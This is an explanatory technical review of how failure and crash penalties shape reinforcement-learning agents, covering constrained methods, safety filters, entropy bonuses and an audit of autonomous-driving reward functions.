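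A large failure penalty also makes neural networks harder to train. They usually learn values by minimizing squared error, so failing to predict a penalty of −1,000 adds a million times as much to the loss as failing to predict a reward of 1. Training then mostly reduces errors in states near failure. An error of 1% of the penalty is 10, which can be larger than any difference in value between safe actions.

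A large penalty also discourages practice. Suppose that an agent receives 1 for success and −p for failure, and that it can always earn 0 by standing still. If it succeeds with probability q, trying returns q − (1 − q)p, which is positive only if

q > p / (1 + p).

With a penalty of 2, the agent must succeed in more than 67% of its attempts for trying to have a higher expected reward than standing still, which earns 0. With a penalty of 10 it must succeed in more than 91%, and with 1,000 in more than 99.9%. An untrained agent succeeds far less often. If it discovers early on that standing still earns 0, it may stop trying and never acquire the skill it needs. The optimal policy, which succeeds every time, is the same for all three penalties.

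Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations trap agents in overly cautious behaviour. They give the policy more information instead of changing the penalty. The agent learns from experience how close each state is to a violation and receives this estimate along with its ordinary observations. It can then be careful near danger without avoiding every unfamiliar state. In their experiments, this improved task performance and reduced violations during training.

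An older comparison shows that penalising an agent more can make it less safe. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave simulated balls and spaceships a reward of −1 whenever they came within a certain margin of a forbidden region. They varied the margin, not the size of the penalty. Violations fell at first as the margin widened. Beyond some width, returns dropped and violations rose again because the agent had too little unpenalised space left to learn the task in.

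Dalal and colleagues preferred a safety layer, a small program between the policy and the machine. It uses a learned linear model of how each action changes the distance to the limit. If the model predicts that an action will cross the limit, the layer changes the action just enough to prevent this. In their tests, the layer led to far fewer violations than the best margin. But the model predicts only one step ahead, so the layer cannot help an agent already in an unviable state.

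### Letting the penalty follow a limit

The designer can instead state how much failure is acceptable and let a program adjust the penalty during training. This turns the task into a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate expected cost below a limit d. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the share of runs that fail.

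The most common approach, the *Lagrangian method*, trains the agent on reward − λ × cost. The multiplier λ plays the part of the failure penalty. After each round of training, the program measures the average cost J and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent fails too often and falls while it is safer than it has to be.

Suppose λ starts at 0 in the corridor with an exact threshold of 0.73, with η = 0.1 and d = 0. λ rises by 0.1 each round the agent takes the slope, reaching 0.8 after eight rounds. The agent then switches permanently to the safe route. The corridor with a threshold of 11.26 would need 113 rounds, all ending in failure. A larger η would reduce the number of rounds but could overshoot the threshold by more.

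If the designer tolerates failure in 5% of runs, the multiplier λ never settles. Once the agent is on the safe route, λ falls by 0.005 per round until it drops below 0.73. The agent then takes the slope again, λ jumps by 0.095, and the cycle repeats every 20 rounds. The agent meets the limit on average, but its policy in any given round is either perfectly safe or certain to fail, so the designer may end up with the failing policy depending on when training stops.

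A limit of zero removes the cycle, because J can't be negative and so λ can't fall. The learned Minmax penalty also moves in only one direction. The two methods differ mainly in speed, because the designer chooses the multiplier's step size, while the Minmax rule takes its scale directly from the values. A slow multiplier could explain some of TRPO-Lagrangian's failures on PointGoal1-Hard, though *ROSARL* did not test this.

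Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) write in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* that Lagrangian methods for constrained reinforcement learning need intricate reward engineering and tuning, and that hard constraints often lower performance. They propose new value functions that give reward and penalty separate thresholds instead of adding them together.

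Another family of methods raises the penalty before the agent reaches the limit. A *log barrier*, for example, subtracts −log(d − J) from the objective. With d = 0.05, this term is 3.0 when the agent never fails, 4.6 when it fails in 4% of runs and 6.9 at 4.9%, and it grows without bound as the failure rate approaches 5%. The penalty already influences the agent well inside the limit, so the agent does not have to exceed the limit to find out where it is. With d = 0, the term is undefined even for an agent that never fails, so a log barrier can only be used when some risk is tolerated.

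*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops the idea in an algorithm called IP3O. It adds an incentive for staying inside the limit and a progressively increasing penalty, because ordinary policy updates tend to become unstable near the limit. The paper also bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Smooth penalties with a finite coefficient usually leave some shortfall, as the example from *CSPO* showed.

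Some algorithms don't combine reward and cost into one objective. They reduce the cost when the agent is over the limit and increase the reward when it is under. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that when violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, these methods, and others that combine the reward and cost update directions by simple rules, work almost exclusively on the cost, so the agent learns little about the task. It judges that existing methods given hard limits either violate them or achieve safety with extremely low task performance. *SB-TRPO* proposes updates that lean towards safety but continue to improve the reward.

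### Turning the limit back into a reward

A multiplier penalises every unit of cost, including units within the limit. Jiang, Mai and colleagues avoid this by adding the cost so far to the state, which lets them penalise only runs that exceed the limit. Suppose a delivery robot may brush against a kerb twice per trip. With a multiplier of 5, each of the first two touches reduces its reward by 5, so it may take a long detour to avoid them. When the state includes the number of touches so far, only the third touch triggers the penalty. The reward again expresses the whole limit, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use it, but the designer still has to make the penalty large enough.

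With an allowance of zero, the record is unnecessary, and the method reduces to a penalty on the first failure. *MOPA* similarly ends each run as soon as the agent violates the constraint. The resulting decision problem has the same optimal value function as the constrained one. The value functions can match only if ending the run is worse than continuing safely, so if each step carries a penalty, the final reward must be low enough to offset the penalties avoided by stopping early.

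### One reward or two signals

Nangue Tasse defends using a single reward, starting from the *reward hypothesis* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If so, a designer who adds a cost function must specify two signals instead of one and solve a new kind of learning problem. Writing a good cost function can also be as hard as writing a good reward.

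*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports that constrained methods kept violating the constraint in Safety Gym even with a limit of zero, and traces the problem to the cost function. An automated search found additional costs with which the trained policies reached zero violations in their tests, with similar task performance. A cost that arrives only on contact with a hazard, like a penalty at the bottom of a long slope, comes too late to show the agent which earlier action was the mistake, and replacing the penalty with a constraint does not solve this.

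A separate cost still has advantages. An engineer or a regulator can interpret a limit such as "fail in at most one run in a thousand", but not a penalty of 50. The limit also doesn't have to change when the designer scales up the task rewards, because the multiplier adjusts. A fixed penalty would have to grow with the rewards. The learned Minmax penalty would adjust too, since it depends on the values, but it doesn't let the designer accept a small risk for a large gain, even in tasks where that is the right choice.

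In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues reject both limits on expected cost and penalties for systems where a single failure would be catastrophic. Such a limit still permits rare disasters, and a penalty works only after the agent has learned from failing. They place a safety filter between the agent and the environment during and after training. A perfect filter replaces an action only if it would take the agent out of the viability kernel, and the replacement keeps the agent inside.

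They prove that such a filter does not reduce performance in the long run. If the agent learns a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, that policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy. The agent needs no failure penalty and doesn't have to know that the filter exists. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, they observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without a filter.

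The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts in a viable state. Building the filter requires the viability kernel, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. A filter that is too strict may block the best safe route, and one that is too lax lets the agent leave the kernel. Oh et al. reply that the designer only has to build the filter once per machine and can reuse it for any number of tasks.

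The agent also comes to depend on the filter. At the fork in the corridor, a filter would redirect every attempt to take the slope onto the safe route, so both choices would earn the same 0.349. The agent would have no reason to prefer the safe route and might keep choosing the slope indefinitely. If someone then removed the filter, the agent would fail on its next run.

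## Problems that no fixed penalty solves exactly

A failure penalty above p* keeps the best policy safe because that policy never incurs it. This argument does not hold if the designer tolerates some risk, if the policy is deliberately random, if noise gives every policy some chance of failing, or if a neural network only approximates the values.

### When the designer allows some risk

Suppose the designer accepts a little failure in exchange for more reward. The task is then a constrained Markov decision process with a positive risk limit d:

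maximise E[G(x, u)] subject to E[ρ(x, u)] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over the policy's random choices, and ρ is the discounted failure. With d = 0, only safe policies qualify, and they never incur the penalty. With d above 0, the best permitted policy may sometimes fail and incur the penalty, so the proof that a large penalty is harmless no longer works.

Massiani and colleagues show the consequence in an example with two states, γ = 0.1 and d = 0.01. The agent starts in the safe state and chooses once between staying, which gives no reward, and a risky action that leads to the failure state. There it receives a reward of 1, weighted by 0.1, and one step later the penalty p, weighted by 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected reward and its discounted failure are both 0.1θ. Since discounted failure cannot exceed d, θ can be at most 0.1, and the best policy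 takes the risky action with exactly that probability, for a return of 0.01.

In the penalised problem, the agent instead maximises

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ × (1 − 0.1p).

With a penalty of 9, this is 0.01θ, so the agent always takes the risky action. With a penalty of 11, it is −0.01θ, so the agent never does. θ = 0.1 is optimal only at p = 10, where every other θ is also optimal because they all score 0. A learning algorithm could then end up with the right policy, an overly cautious one or one that always fails.

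The critical penalty is also the same for every positive limit. A designer who allows a discounted failure of 0.05 needs θ = 0.5, and 10 is again the only penalty that permits it. The designer therefore can't use the size of the penalty to specify how much risk is acceptable.

Constrained problems of this kind have a property called *strong duality*, which guarantees that for some penalty, the optimal values of the penalised and constrained problems match once the expected penalty for the permitted risk is added back. In the example, the permitted 10% chance of failure gives an expected penalty of 0.1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.01. Adding this to the penalised score of 0 gives 0.01, the return of the best permitted policy. Strong duality also guarantees that at least one optimal policy of the penalised problem solves the constrained one, but not that all of them do. Massiani and colleagues require every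 optimal policy to be safe, and they conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks with a tolerated risk.

This happens because reward alone gives an agent no reason to mix two actions unless both have the same value. When the limit on failure is zero, the agent doesn't need to mix actions. The problem is then an ordinary one inside the viability kernel, with an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

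A limit on discounted failure can also permit more failure than it seems to. If the agent in the example could choose again at every step for as long as it stayed safe, it could take the risky action with probability 1/11 each time and still meet the limit of 0.01. Its probability of having failed would be 61% after ten choices and would approach 100% over time. The limit would still be met because discounting gives late failures almost no weight.

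### Adding the remaining budget to the state

One response is to record in the state how much of the allowance is left, much as the delivery robot's state recorded its touches of the kerb. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, treat the limit d as a budget for costs. They add the remaining budget b to the state, start it at d and update it after each step:

b′ = (b − cost) / γ_c,

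where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Once b drops below 0, the agent receives a fixed penalty n at every step in place of its usual reward.

Exceeding the cost limit thus becomes a way of entering a failure set. Since costs are never negative, a run that has gone over its limit stays over it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this to show that limiting total cost is equivalent to requiring that each step's cost not exceed the remaining budget. The same position can be viable with a budget of 5 and unviable with a budget of 0. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies this idea to agents that learn from recorded data, using a separate safe set for each remaining budget. Every state in such a set has at least one safe action.

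Sootla and colleagues prove a stricter guarantee. If n is infinite, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that some policy has a finite expected cost. The optimal values for finite n approach those for infinite n as n grows.

However, this changes the problem. In the two-state example, a run that fails has a discounted cost of 0.1, and a run that doesn't fail has none. A budget of 0.01 would rule out the risky action, and a budget of 0.1 would allow it every time. No budget produces the 10% chance that was optimal under the average limit. Budgets are more useful for costs that build up in small amounts, such as seconds spent too close to a hazard.

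Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each resulting policy on 100 runs. One task was to swing up a pendulum with a cost budget of 30. When the state included the budget, three standard algorithms stayed within it in every test run, while Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some. In a double-pendulum task, Lagrangian methods and CPO met the limit on average by favouring performance from some starting positions and safety from others.

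This works well only if the agent can see the budget. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty in the double-pendulum task but removed the budget from the state, the agent left much of the budget unused and performed the task worse. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying runs with high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced new outliers. Sootla and colleagues attribute these to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs per step were between 0 and 1, and note that the differences were small.

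The method also adds a variable to the state for each limit, so the agent may need more data than it would with a multiplier. Its guarantee applies only to the finished policy, so the agent can still exceed the limits while it is learning.

#### Limiting the excess instead of the average

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) also add the cost so far to the state, but they use a multiplier to limit the expected excess over the budget. With a budget of 25, a limit on average cost would let a run with a cost of 20 offset one with a cost of 30, whereas their limit still counts the second run's excess of 5. They argue that average limits allow a policy to be overly cautious most of the time and catastrophic on rare occasions.

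They tested this on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives results for a budget of 25, from 1,000 runs of each of five trained agents.

| Limit used in training | Average return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess over the budget, many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
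| Excess over the budget, this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Limiting the excess instead of the average cut the share of runs over budget to about a quarter and lowered the return by only 2%. Agents trained for this one budget exceeded it even less often but had lower returns. Training with many budgets lets the designer choose the budget afterwards without retraining.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also gave each kind of cost its own budget. In a harder version of the task, with separate costs for hazards, for touching vases and for moving them, a budget of 15 for each gave a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. A single budget for the sum gave a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

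They found that the budget worked much better without discounting. Dividing by the discount factor at every step inflates early differences. With a factor of 0.99, an unspent budget of 10 grows to about 1,500 after 500 steps, and the agent has to learn how to act over this whole range. But they have no theoretical explanation for the choice and no guarantee for the method as a whole. The trained agent went over budget in 9.4% of runs, although its own constraint formally allowed no excess.

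A policy can also stay within a limit on total cost and still take isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes checking each action as the agent runs. The program calculates a cost threshold from the remaining budget and time and the current situation, and changes any proposed action that would exceed it.

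#### A penalty that grows with past violations

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep the limit on average cost but apply it to tasks that never end. They add the total violation so far, z, to the state. It rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent does better than the limit requires. The agent then receives

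r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the total after the step. The potential Φ is 0 as long as z is negative. Above 0 it first rises as Λz²/(2W), and beyond z = W it continues as a straight line with slope Λ.

With Λ = 4 and W = 100, for example, the penalty for one more unit of violation is 0.02 if z was 0, about 2 if it was 50, and 4 if it was 100 or more. An agent that has done better than required can take risks without a penalty, and it becomes more careful as violations add up. It can therefore balance reward against risk over time without the exact tie that a fixed penalty needs.

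The added terms have the form of potential-based shaping and cancel in the same way, except that the potential at the end is not 0. This leaves −Φ(final z), which would be a mistake in ordinary shaping but is the penalty here.

Yu and colleagues prove that with high probability, both the total violation and the reward lost compared with the best permitted policy grow roughly in proportion to √T over T steps, so their averages per step shrink towards zero. The slope of Φ never exceeds Λ, so the penalty for a single step stays bounded. An adaptive multiplier would change the reward function during training, but this method doesn't.

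The proof covers only tasks small enough for a table of states, with known rewards and costs. The designer must also know the margin by which some policy can beat the limit, because Λ depends on it. The proof also assumes that the agent can't permanently lose access to states that matter in the long run. This excludes failures like a robot's fall from a shelf, after which nothing can reduce z again.

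### Policies that stay random

Many training methods reward the agent for acting unpredictably, which helps it to explore. They measure unpredictability by *entropy*, which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action in a state and ln k if it chooses evenly among k actions. The agent maximises

expected return + α × expected discounted entropy,

where α, the *temperature*, sets how much randomness is worth.

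This bonus breaks the assumption that an optimal policy takes only the best actions. Instead, the optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value, including later bonuses. Because this probability is never 0, Massiani and colleagues find in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty makes the optimal policy exactly safe.

Suppose the agent has one safe action and one unsafe action, and the temperature α is 1. If the safe action is worth 5 more, the agent takes the unsafe one 0.67% of the time. If it is worth 10 more, the rate drops to 0.0045%, but an agent that faces this choice 1,000 times still has a 4.4% chance of taking the unsafe action at least once. If α doubles to 2, a difference of 10 again gives 0.67%, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature to keep the agent equally safe.

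Massiani and colleagues prove two results that are nearly as useful as exact safety. For any δ above 0, a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each action that leaves the viability kernel at or below δ. A finite penalty can also make the most likely action safe in every viable state. An engineer can therefore train a stochastic policy and then deploy it by always taking the most likely action, as is common practice.

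#### Entropy near a cliff

The entropy bonus also tends to keep a safe agent away from danger. The agent can spread its choices only over viable actions, so it has lower entropy, and gets a smaller bonus, where few actions are viable.

Massiani and colleagues show this on a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row and the target along the right side. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and loses 1 per step. In one version, a fence blocks every move into the cliff. At a low temperature, the agent's most likely path runs close to the cliff. As the temperature rises, the path gets longer and moves away from the cliff. If the agent receives only the bonus and no reward for the task, its most likely path from the left leads to the top left corner instead of the target.

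Without the fence, the agent can enter the cliff, where it receives a penalty once and stays forever. It keeps receiving the entropy bonus there, as it would at the target. With four actions and γ = 0.95, staying in either place is worth α × ln 4 / 0.05 ≈ 27.7α. The cliff is closer to the start, so without a penalty the agent has no reason to walk around it.

High temperatures push the agent away from the cliff if the penalty is large enough, but they also raise the penalty needed. Next to the cliff, an agent that never enters it can choose among at most three of its four moves, which limits its entropy to 1.10. Inside the cliff it can use all four, which allows an entropy of up to 1.39. The temperature multiplies this difference, and in the experiment high enough temperatures outweighed any fixed penalty.

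#### The pendulum and the hopper

The other two experiments used neural networks and a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic. Massiani and colleagues trained 25 agents without noise at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. They then tested each agent for 100 episodes, in which it took its most likely actions and they added random disturbances of up to ±ε to the motor commands.

In the pendulum task, the agent started upright and failed if it leaned 90° or more, which incurred a penalty of 90. The reward was highest at 40°, but the motor was too weak to hold the pendulum there, so the agent got the most reward by leaning as far as it safely could. Agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright, which lowered their return but left more room for error. The table shows how often they avoided failure.

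| Temperature | No disturbance | ε = 1 | ε = 1.6 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 96% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

Without disturbances, the penalty alone kept every agent safe. The temperature affected safety once conditions were worse than in training. With disturbances of 2, which are as large as the strongest command the agent could give, the agents trained at a temperature of 0.9 still stayed up in two thirds of the episodes.

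The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. Massiani and colleagues describe a penalty of 500 for falling, but their table of settings lists 300. With disturbances of up to half the strongest command, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 31% of episodes, compared with 92% for those trained at 0.8. The more robust agents hopped more slowly.

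At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to stand still and collect only the reward for staying upright. This may well be the safest behaviour available, but it does not complete the task. Massiani and colleagues warn that high temperatures can prevent an agent from completing a task that requires going near danger. If robustness is the aim, they also advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature during training.

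In these two tasks, unlike in the cliff task, failure ended the episode and so stopped the entropy bonus. Losing the bonus acts as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature, which lowers the explicit penalty needed. Massiani and colleagues also prove that, among safe policies, the optimal one collects more entropy as the temperature rises and approaches the policy that maximises entropy alone. They rely on the experiments and an informal argument, not a proof, to link more entropy to fewer failures under disturbances.

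### When every policy can fail

The finite-penalty theorem also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If there are random disturbances, a designer can replace the viability kernel with the *invariance kernel*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever disturbance occurs. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 48 metres to stop if its brakes always deliver 8 m/s². If a wet patch may cut this to 5 m/s², the car needs 77 metres, so at that speed the invariance kernel excludes states between 48 and 77 metres from the wall. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to extend to this smaller set but don't prove it.

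Sometimes the invariance kernel is empty. If wind gusts can be arbitrarily strong, for example, no position is perfectly safe for a drone, even on a calm day. No safe policy exists in such cases, so no penalty can make the best policy safe. Massiani and colleagues say that their definition of safety doesn't suit these systems, and they expect penalties to make policies worse at the task.

Suppose the drone can fly a delivery fast, fly it slowly, or stay in its shelter, which has a small chance of collapsing.

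| Choice | Expected reward | Chance of failure | Best when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly fast | 1 | 1% | below 57 |
| Fly slowly | 0.6 | 0.3% | between 57 and 300 |
| Stay in the shelter | 0 | 0.1% | above 300 |

When a safe policy exists, the designer can set the penalty far above the threshold without changing the best policy, but when every policy can fail, as here, each increase may change it. With a penalty of 1,000, the drone's best policy is to stay in its shelter, where it delivers nothing and still fails in one run out of a thousand. The designer therefore has to decide how much reward to give up for a smaller chance of failure.

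Setting a limit on the failure rate instead leads back to the earlier problem with tolerated risk. If the designer accepts a failure rate of 0.5%, the best policy flies fast in about 29% of runs and slowly in the rest, for an expected reward of 0.71. This mixture is optimal only at a penalty of about 57.1, and at that penalty every other mixture of fast and slow flights is equally good.

An infinite penalty is even worse when noise can push every policy over its budget, because every policy then has an infinite expected cost and a careful one scores no better than a reckless one. The guarantee in *Sauté RL* doesn't cover this case, since it requires at least one policy with a finite expected cost. A related difficulty is that a limit of exactly zero on the excess may be impossible to meet with any margin, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance.

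### When a neural network stores the values

The theorem's proof treats the value of each state as a separate number, so a larger penalty can lower the values of unviable states without affecting the rest. But a neural network computes all the values from the same parameters, so when training lowers the value of one state, it also changes the values of others, especially similar ones.

A straight line is the simplest approximation that shows the effect. Suppose a robot can stand at positions 1 to 5 on a shelf, with the ledge at 0. Its goal is close to the ledge, so the true values of the five positions are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The value of going over the ledge is −p. The line that best fits these six points by least squares has a slope of

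(p − 1) / 7.

With a penalty below 1, the line slopes down from the ledge, and the robot correctly moves towards its goal. With any larger penalty, the line slopes the other way, and the robot moves to the far end of the shelf. At p = 50, the estimated value is about −16 next to the ledge and about 12 at the far end, although the true values are 5 and 1. In theory, the penalty should not have changed either value.

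A neural network can fit much sharper changes in value than a line can, so it usually makes smaller errors. But the true values may drop abruptly at the boundary of the viability kernel, and a smooth approximation tends to blur the drop. It can undervalue safe states near the boundary, which leads to excessive caution, or overvalue unviable states just beyond it, which leads to failure. A larger penalty makes the drop steeper and harder to fit. Massiani and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to use the smallest sufficient penalty.

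Their later theorems about entropy apply only to exactly optimal policies in systems with finitely many states and actions, so they don't settle whether any finite penalty guarantees safety under approximation, which *Safe Value Functions* left open. Yu and colleagues have no guarantee for approximated values either, and they leave open whether their result extends even to linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks.

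Failure penalties have had mixed results in experiments. Massiani and colleagues cite a Safety Gym benchmark in which methods with a failure penalty found policies that met the constraints and outperformed CPO. In their own experiments, pendulum agents with neural networks never failed without disturbances, but hoppers failed in up to 11% of undisturbed episodes on average, depending on the temperature. The penalty may have been too small for some temperatures, or training may have stopped at a poor policy. Massiani and colleagues suspect that poor training caused the large differences between hoppers trained at the same temperature, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

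## Shaped rewards and crash penalties in autonomous driving

Published rewards for autonomous driving show how designers choose failure penalties in practice. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they had to ask the original authors for details about the other nine.

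The audit uses eight sanity checks, most of which a designer can apply without training an agent. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw: the reward includes shaping with no guarantee that it is harmless, ranks trips differently from people, justifies larger risks than people would accept, or contains a loophole that trained agents exploit. Failing any of the other four is a warning sign. The reward may leave out an outcome that matters or count one twice, the designer may have tuned it by trial and error, or the published description may be incomplete.

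### Rewards for how to drive

The first check follows textbook advice that a reward should measure outcomes, such as arriving or crashing, and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications broke this rule by including shaping, and thought that two more arguably did. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the optimal policies.

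Most shaped reward terms describe what good drivers usually do, so each can discourage safe driving in an unusual situation. The first example in the table comes from the audit, and the others are invented.

| Shaped term | Situation in which it discourages safe driving |
|---|---|
| Penalty for changing lanes | The car ahead is swerving and the next lane is empty |
| Penalty for overlapping the opposite lane | A cyclist needs more room and nothing is coming the other way |
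| Penalty for leaving the centre of the lane | Someone opens the door of a parked car |
| Penalty for steering away from straight ahead | A child runs into the road, too close for braking alone |
| Penalty for waiting at a stop sign after getting the right of way | Another driver is about to run the stop sign |
| Reward for overtaking | A slow lorry is ahead, just before a blind bend |

A crash penalty can outweigh any of these terms if it is large enough compared with all the car's other rewards. The next two checks test whether it is.

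### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The preference-ordering test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so a reward function that gives the crashing car a higher return is flawed.

Knox and colleagues could apply this test to nine of the ten rewards, because a collision seemed impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine ranked the crash above staying parked. A less detailed look at the other nine publications suggested a similar proportion.

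The table lists the nine rewards. The last column, calculated from the other columns, gives the crash penalty at which both trips would have the same return if the rest of the reward were unchanged.

| Task | Crash penalty | Return for crashing halfway | Return for staying parked | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 661.5 |
| City driving, first CARLA paper | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 501 |
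| City driving, after imitating people | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 17,000 |
| City driving, with a motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 3,936 |
| City driving, from camera images | 1 | 599 | 25 | 575 |
| Highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 683.9 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 532,980 |
| Turn at an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Driving through a crowd | about 2,330 | about −2,340 | −120 | 104 |

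(In the last row, the penalty depends on the car's speed. The audit prints a crash return of −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,340, and the audit's later results for this task agree with that figure.)

The crash penalty of 10 in the roundabout reward is far too small. Every tenth of a second, the car receives a reward equal to its speed in metres per second, up to 5, minus a time penalty of 0.1. At 5 metres per second, driving half of an assumed 125-metre route takes 12.5 seconds, or 125 steps, and earns 625 − 12.5 = 612.5. A crash then subtracts 10, the reward from about a fifth of a second of driving, plus 1 for leaving the lane.

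As in the corridor, the other rewards determine how large the crash penalty must be. A penalty of 10 is more than ten times what the intersection task needs, while a penalty of 100 is 170 times too small for one of the city rewards. The required penalty also depends on the length of the trip. The reward in the first CARLA paper is 1 per metre, so without discounting, the required penalty rises from about 500 for a one-kilometre trip to about 5,000 for ten kilometres.

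Discounting raises the crash penalty required in the roundabout task from 661.5 to about 760, because the crash comes after most of the rewards and so is discounted more. The agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, at 0.4 seconds per decision.

### The indifference point

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still make very dangerous driving worthwhile. To measure this, Knox and colleagues add a third trip, in which the car arrives safely. They then look for the success rate q at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

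G(parked) = q × G(success) + (1 − q) × G(crash).

If the car succeeds more often than this, the reward favours driving. If it succeeds less often, the reward favours staying parked.

The intersection task, from Isele and colleagues (2018), gives a reward of 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. The audit assumes that a successful turn takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The three returns are

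G(success) = 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8,

G(parked) = −100 × 0.01 = −1,

G(crash) = −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1.

Solving for q gives

q = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835.

The reward therefore favours attempting the turn even if the car crashes in 16% of its attempts. The audit converts this crash rate to a distance per collision to compare it with human drivers. At the indifference point, where 16.5% of attempts end in a crash, the car completes 0.835 / 0.165 ≈ 5.06 turns for every crash and covers another half turn before crashing. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so the car drives 5.56 × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision. With the discount factor used in training, the figure would be about 0.14 km.

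The crowd-driving reward has an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision, the strictest of the nine. The seven rewards that failed the previous test have no such point, because a drive that is certain to end in a crash scores higher than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues base their human standard on US crash statistics. The US lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving, so the acceptable risk should lie somewhere between the two. They estimate the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the sober rate for that age group by 37. Even the crowd-driving reward would favour a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers.

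That comparison puts the drunk teenager at roughly 2,000 km per collision. For the intersection reward to demand the same, the crash penalty p would have to satisfy

(p − 0.9) / 1.8 ≈ 2,000 / 0.02 = 100,000,

which gives a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. This is somewhat unfair to the intersection task, since turning across traffic is more dangerous per metre than ordinary driving and the human figures cover all roads. But the turn would have to be thousands of times more dangerous to close the gap.

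To keep such a large penalty from making an untrained agent stand still, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a schedule of this general kind, changing the collision weight during training.

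The audit also proposes expressing every term in money, which would give the designer a basis for weighting crashes against progress. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 to the passenger, a crash that kills one person counts as much as 1.16 million trips.

### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues learned from researchers how they had designed the rewards in eight publications. In all eight cases, the researchers wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

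This tuning probably catches the worst loopholes, and the audit found no catastrophic ones in driving. But it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training. A crash penalty may look sufficient after a short run only because the agent has not yet found the behaviour that scores best. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, since the reward suits the one the designer used for tuning. Knox and colleagues see no problem with tuning a separate shaping term in this way, or with correcting the reward when an agent's behaviour shows that the designer misunderstood the goal.

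Some developers now automate reward design. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote the reward terms for a racing game. These fell largely into the same categories as the human designers' terms, including progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing.

### Driving rewards since the audit

In a later review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most driving rewards still simply add up their terms, and that designers who use weights often set them by hand. They note that a crash penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other terms. Apart from the audit's sanity checks, they found no general method for validating a reward, and they consider some of those checks impractical to do by hand for complex driving.

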